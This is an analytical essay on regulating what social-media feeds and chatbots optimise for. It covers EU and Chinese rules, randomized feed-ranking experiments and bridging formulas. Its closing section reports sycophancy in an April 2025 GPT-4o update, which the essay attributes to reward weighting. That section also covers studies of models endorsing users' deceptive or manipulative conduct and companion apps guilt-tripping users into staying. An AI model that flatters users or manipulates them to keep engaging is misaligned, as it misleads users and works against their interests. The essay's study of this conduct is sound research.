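The Commission became more specific on 6 November 2026, in separate preliminary findings about the For You feed. The more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of that type the feed recommends, and the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* argues that this can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. (Findings in July had dealt with the protection of minors.)

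According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026), officials wanted TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, rather than on signals such as how long they watch. One official told journalists that the case addressed a business model built on engagement. Officials also found that TikTok's existing "dispersion" techniques for mixing up the feed were ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

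By this stage the process duty had come close to a mandate, because the Commission had rejected TikTok's remedies and named the one it wanted. That isn't necessarily improper, since Article 35 requires measures to be effective and the Commission says TikTok's were not. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that the findings also matter for other very large platforms with similar feeds. Those platforms could learn what the general duty requires of them from a dispute with one competitor.

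The evidence about how the feed behaves is stronger than the evidence about its effects on people. Investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. According to Martin, one official said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm. This makes sense, because test accounts can show whether a feed narrows without revealing how. But the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which prevents outside researchers from repeating the work. Test accounts also can't show whether a feed makes people depressed, so the claim of harm rests on research and expert opinion.

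The Commission insisted that the case wasn't about removing content. Investigators had deliberately chosen videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. Still, someone had to judge that repetition mattered for videos about sadness and dieting in particular. The proposed remedy is more neutral than that judgment, since a rule favoring explicit preferences applies to videos on any subject. It would also let a teenager who asks for dieting videos keep getting them.

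TikTok rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The company can examine the Commission's evidence and respond before any final decision. If the Commission confirms a violation, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and TikTok can appeal to the EU's courts. No final decision on either set of findings was publicly known by early December 2026.

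TikTok could instead offer binding commitments, as it did in 2024 over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching and liking videos. It withdrew the rewards from the EU about three and a half months after the Commission opened that case. But it had far less to lose by withdrawing them than it would by changing the For You feed.

### Expression as one right among several

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression in Article 11, but also privacy, children's interests and the freedom to conduct a business. Under Article 52, a law may limit any of these rights if the limit is necessary and proportionate, preserves the essence of the right, and serves a recognized public interest or protects other people's rights.

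A European court can therefore accept that a rule affects the platform's and users' freedom of expression, and ask whether the benefit justifies the burden. It doesn't have to decide first whether a feed ranked for engagement expresses anything, the issue on which Judge Davila decided the Californian case. This approach makes the evidence of harm central, whereas California has so far been able to avoid it. It also gives judges a lot of discretion, which makes the result harder for a company to predict.

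European human rights law is also more tolerant of duties like the Fairness Doctrine. No American station ever lost its licence for unfairness alone. In *NIT S.R.L. v. Moldova* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, considered a television station close to the opposition that had lost its licence after repeatedly failing to give balanced news coverage. The court ruled by 14 votes to three that this did not violate free expression, partly because the authorities had tried milder penalties first.

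This tolerance makes it important who enforces the rules. The Commission, which is led by politicians, investigates, decides and fines. In August 2024, shortly before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the DSA, sent Musk a public letter reminding him of X's duties and warning about the spread of harmful content. The Commission said Breton had not cleared the letter with its president. It did not penalize X for the interview, but the letter resembles the FCC's raised eyebrow because a broad duty gave an official grounds to warn a platform about a political broadcast before it happened.

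### Proposals that would name the goal

Two proposals from autumn 2026 would make the EU's rules more direct. In November 2025 the European Parliament had called for a ban on engagement-based recommender systems for minors (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). The Commission responded by proposing the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Most coverage focused on the minimum age of 15 for opening an account without a parent (European Commission, *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*).

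Its Article 9 is a goal ban. It would bar companies from designing or operating social media and video platforms in ways "intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors" (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). Examples include autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, and rewards that users lose unless they keep coming back. The words "or likely" matter because a company that keeps whichever version brings children back most often may never write down that it wants compulsive use.

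Another provision would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired it. The word "solely" could make the provision almost useless. In the invented two-item feed, a platform that gave the survey term a weight of 0.1 would no longer rely solely on engagement, but item A would still lead by 0.87 to 0.29.

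The EU has a legal reason as well as a practical one for regulating design. National governments have traditionally been responsible for judging media content for children, under their powers over culture. Dreyer explains in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that rules about recommender systems, notifications and default settings apply largely regardless of content, so the Commission can base them on its power over the EU's internal market. The limits on the EU's authority therefore discourage it from dictating which views or subjects feeds should promote.

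The second proposal, the Digital Fairness Act of 11 November, would protect consumers of all ages. It would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

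Consumer law traditionally protects people's decisions to buy things. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proposal makes clear that continuing to use a service also counts as a "transactional decision". This would let regulators treat manipulating someone into scrolling for another hour like manipulating them into a purchase. A separate article would forbid companies to undermine the new rules through interface design, which would cover tricks like Meta's resetting feed.

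According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, the proposal includes an off switch for addictive features. This is a choice duty, with the usual weakness of such duties. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it leaves too much of the work to users.

Industry-friendly critics have the opposite complaint. In a statement from the technology think tank ITIF (2026), Patrick Grady argued that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder and that the Commission had confused addiction with engagement. He suggested that an absorbing book might also be addictive by the Commission's definition. Grady is right about the terminology, and "excessive" is hard to apply. But a regulator doesn't need a clinical diagnosis to object to a reminder that users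 can't effectively act on, or to a "not interested" button that stops working. His objection is much stronger against a ban on engaging design as such than against a requirement to let people stop.

Neither proposal is law. The KIDS Act needs the support of the Parliament and the member states (Smalley, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*, 2026), and so does the Digital Fairness Act. That act would apply 12 months after entering into force and let the Commission impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

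### China's 2022 recommendation rules

China's Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation took effect on 1 March 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, issued them with three other agencies. The Provisions combine all four kinds of rule.

Article 6 is a goal mandate. In translation, companies must "uphold mainstream value orientations" and "vigorously disseminate positive energy", a Communist Party phrase for uplifting content that supports the social order. Article 11 requires them to present information consistent with mainstream values in prominent places such as home pages and trending-search lists.

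Article 8 combines a goal ban with a process duty. Companies may not set up models that violate the law or ethics, "such as by leading users to addiction or excessive consumption", and must regularly review their models, data and results. Article 17 is a choice duty much like the EU's. Platforms must let users turn off recommendations or get ones not based on their personal characteristics, and must let them delete the labels attached to them.

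Article 12 encourages platforms to remove duplicates and break up runs of similar items. The Commission found the same kind of technique, dispersion, ineffective on TikTok, whose parent company, ByteDance, also runs Douyin, the Chinese equivalent. So when a rule names an engineering method, platforms may adopt the method without achieving the intended result.

Companies whose services can influence public opinion or mobilize people must also file their algorithms with the CAC within ten working days of launching them. The CAC published its first list of 30 in August 2022, including systems from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Each public entry briefly describes how an algorithm works, where the company uses it and its intended purpose. Requiring companies to declare a feed's purpose is sensible, but in a few sentences a company can say that its feed helps users find content they like without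 mentioning the metric its engineers try to raise. The companies also submit a security self-assessment, which the public can't read.

### Campaigns and enforcement

The maximum fine under the 2022 rules is 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. That is negligible for ByteDance, but the authorities have other ways to punish the company. In 2018, before these rules existed, they shut down its popular joke app, Neihan Duanzi. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologized for content that did not accord with "core socialist values" and promised to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. That experience gives ByteDance reason to take Article 6 seriously even though the fine is small.

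The CAC enforces many of its rules through campaigns. From November 2024 to February 2025, it and three other agencies targeted feeds that trap users in "information cocoons", which are similar to what the Commission calls rabbit holes. They told platforms not to push highly repetitive content that induces addiction, and to inspect their own systems first.

In spring 2025 Douyin published an explanation of its recommender system, including the same kind of ranking score that X uses and tools for widening what a user sees. This was more than most platforms had disclosed before the campaign, but outsiders could not check the explanation against the weights in use or see whether ordinary users' feeds had become more varied.

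Changes to features are easier to confirm. In 2021, as the Chinese government was tightening its rules on children's use of games and apps, Douyin limited users it identified as under 14 to 40 minutes a day, blocked them overnight, and showed them more science, art and history. That limit is stricter than the one Meta accepted five years later, so technical difficulty is no excuse for not having such limits.

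### Companions and "design goals"

In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules on human-like AI services, meaning assistants that imitate a personality and interact with users emotionally. The rules would bar providers from having "design goals" of replacing social interaction, controlling users' psychology or "inducing addiction and dependence".

Proving a breach would require evidence of what the developers were aiming for, such as training instructions or the metrics used to choose between versions. The European proposal's "intended or likely" wording deals with this problem better.

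Other parts of the draft are easier to check. The service would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, let them leave without obstruction, and have a person take over when a user expressed an intention to commit suicide. But the draft required training data to reflect core socialist values, so users protected from emotional manipulation would still get politically approved answers.

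Five agencies issued the final measures in April 2026, effective 15 July. The measures ban providers from offering minors virtual partners or virtual relatives, whereas the draft had let minors use emotional companions with a guardian's consent.

### What the regulators can see

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Goals named in current law | None for ranking | Mainstream values, "positive energy" and no inducing addiction |
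| What officials can demand | Internal documents, data, explanations of algorithms, and access to premises | Filings, self-assessments, logs and technical assistance |
| What the public can read | Main parameters, and edited risk assessments and audits | Short registry entries |
| Who can overrule the regulator | Independent EU courts | Courts under Communist Party leadership |

Regulators in the European Union and China can both see enough to enforce a rule about feeds. Neither has published a controlled comparison of what users received before and after its rules took effect, so there is good evidence that features and menus changed but little evidence that ranking changed.

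Platforms could supply that evidence, because they routinely keep some users on an older version. An internal TikTok review, which Bloomberg reported and Martin describes, involved about 10% of users, from whom the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. A regulator that wants a comparison group therefore has to limit how long platforms can withhold a safety measure, and from whom.

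China has shown that a government can put goals into law and make the largest platforms respond, but it has not solved the problem of defining those goals. "Mainstream values" is at least as vague as "the public interest", and companies learn what it means from punishments. In September 2025 the CAC disciplined Xiaohongshu, Weibo and Kuaishou, three large social platforms, partly because trivial celebrity news kept appearing on their trending lists. Canada's regulator has a more concrete test, since it can check a program's credits to see whether the program is Canadian.

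Later that month the CAC began a two-month campaign against content that "maliciously" stirs up negative emotions. Its targets included incitement to violence, but also posts claiming that hard work or study is useless. Such posts can be repetitive and depressing, and a feed full of them might harm a teenager in much the way the Commission describes. They also express a common complaint about an economy in which many young graduates can't find work. A tool that breaks up a run of sad videos can also break up a run of complaints, and a Chinese user has no independent court to ask whether a post was demoted for being depressing or for being a complaint.

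## Experiments that changed what a feed optimizes for

Academics and platforms have run controlled experiments in which they change how a feed ranks posts for some users, leave it unchanged for others, and measure the difference. These experiments are the best available evidence on whether a new objective would give people the benefits a goal mandate is meant to provide. Regulators in Europe and China have not published comparisons of this kind.

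### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook changed its feed for everyone in 2018, so outsiders can't compare users who got the new ranking with users who didn't. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that January that his product teams' goal would now be to help people have "more meaningful social interactions", Fortune (2018) reported. The company chose a public-spirited goal that a regulator could have set in the same words, and it had to turn that goal into a number, which makes the episode the closest thing yet to a goal mandate at full scale.

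Facebook's metric was a points total for likes, comments and other reactions, including replies to event invitations. Facebook introduced it because users had begun to like, comment and reshare less, according to CNN's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, which draws on internal documents. The company built the first version in just over a month at the end of 2017, before Zuckerberg's announcement. A spokeswoman told CNN that a good deal of research had gone into it and that earlier rankings had also used likes, comments and shares. Emoji reactions, including the angry face, had counted five times as much as a like since 2017, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*.

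Arguments also produce comments. In 2018, BuzzFeed's head, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are guilty of saying. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that the list drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or fighting about race, while the company's news videos and articles about animals struggled. Political parties in the EU, Taiwan and India told Facebook that the change had pushed them towards negative messages, according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*.

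Facebook's research was consistent with the complaints of publishers and parties, though they have reasons to blame an algorithm for their own choices. The company found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxic comments on politics or low-quality news. Giving that reaction less weight limited the spread of such content, and Facebook eventually cut the weight to zero, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. Zuckerberg was slower to accept other fixes because he worried that they would reduce engagement.

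A regulator who checked this goal by counting comments would have found Facebook fully compliant, much as the FCC could count Univision's hours of children's programs.

### What users say they want

A platform can also ask people what they value and add a prediction of their answers to the ranking score, like the "worthwhile" term in the earlier two-item example. YouTube has long used surveys in this way, according to *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024). Another option is quality ratings, which can come from experts who grade news sources or from software that scores how constructive a comment is.

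Researchers call what people say they want their stated preferences, and what they click on their revealed preferences. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, measured stated preferences by giving each participant ten coins to divide among posts according to how much similar content they would like in an ideal feed. It counted participants as having a gap between their stated and revealed preferences if they had engaged with low-quality news but gave it one coin or none.

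Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for the same gap on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected, for each, the top ten tweets from the engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each user about every tweet. They reported results in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much answers normally vary. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

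The tweets ranked by engagement expressed more anger than the recent ones (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24 SD). They also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD). Users wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more overall (0.06 SD), but among political tweets they preferred the recent ones (0.18 SD).

Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to simulate a different feed, choosing the ten tweets that each user most wanted from the pool of about twenty. This feed contained less anger and less partisan hostility, but nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The pool may have contained few civil tweets from opponents, because it was small and half of it had been chosen for engagement.

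When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, the simulated feed had much less hostility and no extra tilt towards the reader's own side. In the United States, a law requiring that tie-breaking rule would be harder to defend in court than one that relies only on users' survey answers, because it explicitly treats hostility as bad. But relying only on survey answers could narrow what people see.

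More recent work on X supports the finding about engagement. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to label the values, such as tradition or caring, expressed in the feeds of 715 Americans. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their own values (a rank correlation of 0.30). The values the algorithm amplified had a weak negative correlation with users' own values (−0.15), which was stronger for Democrats than for Republicans.

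Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies hardly did, probably because people often reply to argue. X has given predicted replies heavy weight, so this could explain much of the mismatch. The evidence on replies is thin, though. The analysis covered 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, and only about 65 of those were replies if the share was the same as in the study's engagement overall (6.8%).

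### Turning the ranking off

Lawmakers who want an alternative to engagement ranking usually choose a chronological feed. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans say they prefer a chronological feed, while 26% prefer an algorithmic one. Among the heaviest users, 44% prefer the algorithmic feed and 38% the chronological one.

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved more than 20,000 Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent less time on the apps and saw a quite different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and feelings about the other party didn't detectably change. Related experiments that removed reshared posts, or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, found no effect on attitudes either. Many people took these results to mean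 that ranking matters little for politics.

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased users' engagement by 0.14 SD and moved their opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no measurable effect on users' opinions.

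The reason seems to be that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch. If so, the 2020 experiments could have found no effect because they removed the algorithm after it had already changed whom people followed. Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it over the default, so they may not be typical. Neither switch changed affective polarization, which is how much people dislike the other party compared with their own.

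This complicates rules that require platforms to offer a choice of feed, such as the EU's. A user who leaves a profiled feed after five years still follows accounts that the feed helped to choose. A chronological default for new users might matter more than letting existing users turn profiling off, but no one has tested that.

### Moving hostile posts down

Researchers can use a browser extension to change one thing about a feed at a time, whereas an off switch changes everything at once. The extension intercepts the posts a platform sends to someone's computer and displays them in a different order. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains how to do this without the platform's cooperation.

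*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) applied the method to X before the 2024 election. An AI model checked each political post for eight signs of partisan or antidemocratic hostility, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party. In one experiment, the extension moved posts with at least four of these signs far down the feed. In the other, it added such posts. Across both experiments, 1,256 people completed the ten days, with feeds altered only in the last seven.

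Participants rated the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated it 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did. The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Neither change to the feed significantly affected how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted.

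The extension removed about 91% of the hostile posts from view, a drastic intervention to produce a shift of two degrees. A law requiring this method would also need an official definition of partisan hostility, so in the United States it would face the same objections as a civility rule.

### How bridging works

A bridging formula is meant to avoid that problem by favoring items approved by people who usually disagree, so that nobody has to decide which opinions are acceptable. In the simplest version, a platform estimates approval separately in two groups and multiplies the results.

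| Invented post | Approval in group A | Approval in group B | Average (equal groups) | Bridging score (A × B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on group B's leader | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Explanation of a local tax | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Video of a dog | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 |

The attack has a higher average approval than the explanation, but the explanation's bridging score is twice as high. Bridging also protects the smaller group. If group A made up four-fifths of the audience, the attack's average approval would rise to 0.66, but its bridging score would stay at 0.08.

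Real systems usually infer the groups from behavior. X's Community Notes, which attaches users' corrections to posts, fits an equation to past ratings:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The last term absorbs approval that comes from sharing a side, and X displays notes for which the helpfulness term is high enough.

Bridging rewards whatever offends nobody, as the dog video shows. A platform can limit the formula to posts about public affairs, but then it has to decide which posts those are. Bridging is also vulnerable to fake accounts. If a campaign planted enough of them to make up 30% of group B's raters, and all of them approved of the attack, the attack's approval in group B would rise to 0.37 and its bridging score to 0.30, well above the explanation's.

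Bridging also favors what both sides already accept. In Mississippi in 1964, a formula that required approval from both white and Black viewers would probably have ranked news of the civil rights movement very low.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent test of these ideas. It used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users from September 2024 to February 2025. Each of the 9,386 participants either was in a control group or got one of five rankers, three of which the team had chosen through a competition.

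| Ranker | What it did | Effect on dislike of the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, outrage and attacks on identity | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of each party | Not significant |
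| Diverse Approval | Replaced civic posts with ones an AI model expected average supporters of both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted stories from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 SD |

Two of the rankers have "bridging" in their names but score a post's tone. Only Diverse Approval does the kind of bridging calculated above, and it used an AI model's predictions of approval instead of actual ratings. It had no clear effect on polarization, and it reduced the time people spent on X.

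Across all five rankers, polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, about two and a half years' growth at the rate of recent decades. Stray and colleagues compare this with Piccardi's 2.1 degrees, but that figure measures only warmth towards the other party. In the Challenge, part of the change came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party, which not everyone would consider an improvement.

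The team had planned to examine ten outcomes and found significant effects on three. One was time spent, which rose on one platform and fell on the other two. Another was people's experiences on the platforms, which worsened slightly (0.038 SD), mainly with the rankers that added news or challenged stereotypes. The team did not detect any change in well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Even the ranker that added news didn't measurably increase people's knowledge of the news.

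*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* concedes that an effect of 0.03 SD is small but argues that it fits the results of similar experiments. A small effect also matters more because a platform could apply the change to everyone indefinitely. The paper predicts a larger effect if a platform did so, because the change would reach phones, which the extension couldn't, and because creators would start producing more constructive posts.

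That last expectation is plausible but untested. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, likewise argues that people learn from ranking what to post, an effect that short studies of readers miss. But Facebook's experience in 2018 suggests that creators adapt to whatever the score counts. A constructiveness score might encourage constructive posts, or just posts written so that a language model rates them as constructive.

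### Bluesky and the sleep reminder

Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so William Brady and colleagues could control the whole ranking instead of altering a company's existing one. They assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One maximized predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of the most extreme users.

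After the election, the engagement feed showed people 79% more moral outrage and 57% more political posts than the chronological feed, according to a summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. Its users also thought people in their network disliked the other party more. The diversified feed reduced outrage and toxicity compared with the engagement feed, and its users enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. It didn't significantly reduce perceived hostility between the parties, and none of the feeds changed what people posted or liked.

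Brady told Kellogg Insight, in *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), that the team made no "top-down decision about content itself". But Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) explains that the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. For regulators, a limit on how much of a feed the most prolific accounts can fill applies whatever they post, while a rule against toxic posts depends on the content. The experiment tested both changes together, so it can't show whether limiting prolific accounts would work alone.

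In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo (2026) tested a "sleep reminder" campaign meant to reduce late-night use of a short-video platform. Late-night engagement rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign. The campaign had shown people content they turned out to want, and the recommender adjusted its recommendations based on their reactions.

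This is one campaign on one platform, and other reminders may work better. Still, European and Chinese officials have both proposed screen-time breaks or reminders. If a platform adds them while its recommender still maximizes viewing, it should at least stop the recommender from learning from how people respond to them.

### What the alternatives cost a platform

Facebook told investors in January 2018 that changes to its service had cut time spent by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, as Fortune and Nieman Lab reported. The company's chief operating officer said business was strong nonetheless. The figure predates the full introduction of the new "meaningful social interactions" ranking, so it doesn't measure that ranking's effect on time spent.

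Engagement ranking keeps people coming back. Jonathan Stray, who led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, told Tech Policy Press that companies use it for this reason, and that someone who returns for years is probably getting something from the product. However, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which grew out of a workshop with industry staff, concluded that quality ratings and survey answers can raise retention further.

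The Challenge's rankers had small effects on active time, reducing it by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit and increasing it by 0.32 on X. If X's own ranking had already maximized time spent, an outside team working through a browser extension should not have been able to increase it. So a company's claim that a healthier feed would ruin its business deserves some skepticism, though these figures exclude phones, where most people use social media.

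### Better Feeds and long-term holdouts

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, a March 2025 report by researchers and policy experts, proposes rules based on this research. It calls for platforms to optimize for "long-term user value", which the institute's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* defines by users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". The proposals cover transparency about how feeds work, better choices and defaults for users, and tests of long-term impact.

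As a legal standard, long-term user value would have much the same problem as the public interest. A teenager's forward-looking preference, for example, might be to become famous on TikTok. But evidence about long-term user value comes from users instead of a commission, and the standard favors no subject or opinion.

In a long-term holdout, a platform randomly selects a small share of users and exempts them from changes to its ranking for a year or so, then compares them with everyone else. Ordinary product tests often last only weeks, which is long enough to show an increase in clicks but not whether people later regret those clicks or leave the platform.

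An auditor could also use a holdout to check compliance with an order. Suppose a court required Instagram to add users' survey answers to its ranking score. Instagram could leave the survey term out for 1% of users, and the auditor could compare what the two groups saw and how they rated it. If the difference faded as engineers retuned the rest of the formula, the auditor would know that the order had stopped working.

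Only platforms can easily run tests large enough to detect effects this small. A simple comparison needs about 17,400 survey answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 SD. The Challenge received 3,739 responses to its final survey and could find such an effect only by pooling its rankers and using people's earlier answers. A network with hundreds of millions of users could collect that many answers in a day.

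Holdout tests don't measure effects shared by both groups. Users exempted from the main formula would still see posts by creators who had adapted to it, so a test can understate how ranking changes what creators post. Comparing whole countries would capture more of this effect, but countries differ in many other ways.

### What an auditor could verify

An auditor with access to a platform's systems could verify the ranking weights by recalculating the scores of a sample of posts and checking that users saw them in that order. Launch records would show which metrics decided whether a change went ahead, so a company that said its goal was user well-being but released only the versions that increased visits would have trouble hiding it. For experiments, the auditor would need the original data and a list of tests registered in advance. Otherwise, the company could publish only the favorable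 ones.

Outside researchers can check less than a platform can. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 experiments with fake accounts and collected more than 280,000 recommendations. They found that accounts trained on Republican and Democratic videos received systematically different amounts of partisan content. This kind of audit can reveal a pattern worth investigating, but it can't show which objective produced the pattern.

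A company could still comply with a rule while defeating its purpose. It could give survey answers a large weight but ask whether a post was "entertaining" instead of worthwhile, or survey only people who had just finished watching. It could define the groups in a bridging formula so that they hardly disagreed. It could keep the feed compliant and use notifications to recover the lost visits. An auditor can prevent some of this by approving the survey questions and samples beforehand, but each approval gives officials more say over what counts as a good feed.

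Regulators could verify a change of objective more reliably than they could predict its benefits. Ranking clearly changes what people see, and the Bluesky experiment measured large differences. The effects of ranking on what people think are much smaller and vary between studies. On the best evidence so far, a government that ordered less polarizing feeds could expect an improvement of a point or two on a 100-point scale, with some risk that people would like their feeds slightly less.

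## Laws on companion chatbots and flattering assistants

An assistant generates its own words, whereas a feed arranges posts people have written, so a rule about an assistant's objective is closer to a rule about what it may say. Several American states have passed such rules anyway, mostly to protect minors who use companion chatbots. The best-documented failure of this kind happened in OpenAI's ChatGPT, a general assistant that some of these laws may not cover.

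### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI recognized the problem by Sunday, 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

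In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributed the April update's sycophancy partly to the model's rewards. During training, OpenAI scores answers on several signals, such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and the weights on those signals shape the model. The April update added a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

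A hypothetical example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and has a 90% chance. If the thumbs-up signal has a weight of 0.2, the honest answer has the higher expected total, 1.10 to 0.98. Raising the weight to 1 puts the flattering answer ahead, 1.7 to 1.5, even though the formula has no term for flattery or time spent.

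The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable numbers and released it.

Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so a law requiring OpenAI to publish a good goal would have changed nothing.

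After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over personality or reliability problems even when user tests looked good. These commitments were voluntary, and it remained unclear what users wanted. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company soon restored the older model for paying subscribers.

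### Measuring flattery and its effects

Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford University tested 11 models in 2025 and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The team also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

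That last result explains why approval is a poor proxy for a user's interest. However, the experiments measured what people intended to do after a short conversation, not whether they later made up with anyone.

In another study that year, Cheng's team gave models both sides of the same moral conflict. In 48% of cases, the models told whichever person was asking that they were not in the wrong. The team also found that the human preference datasets used in training tend to reward such answers.

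Companion apps can try more directly to keep users in a conversation. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied 1,200 goodbyes on popular companion apps and found that the apps answered about two in five by pressing the user to stay, for instance by appealing to guilt. In their experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People mostly stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

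Evidence about longer use is weaker. In a four-week study of 981 people by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, those who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants decided how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

### Reminders and crisis protocols

The earliest state laws do not regulate what a chatbot optimizes for. New York's 2025 law requires companion services to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

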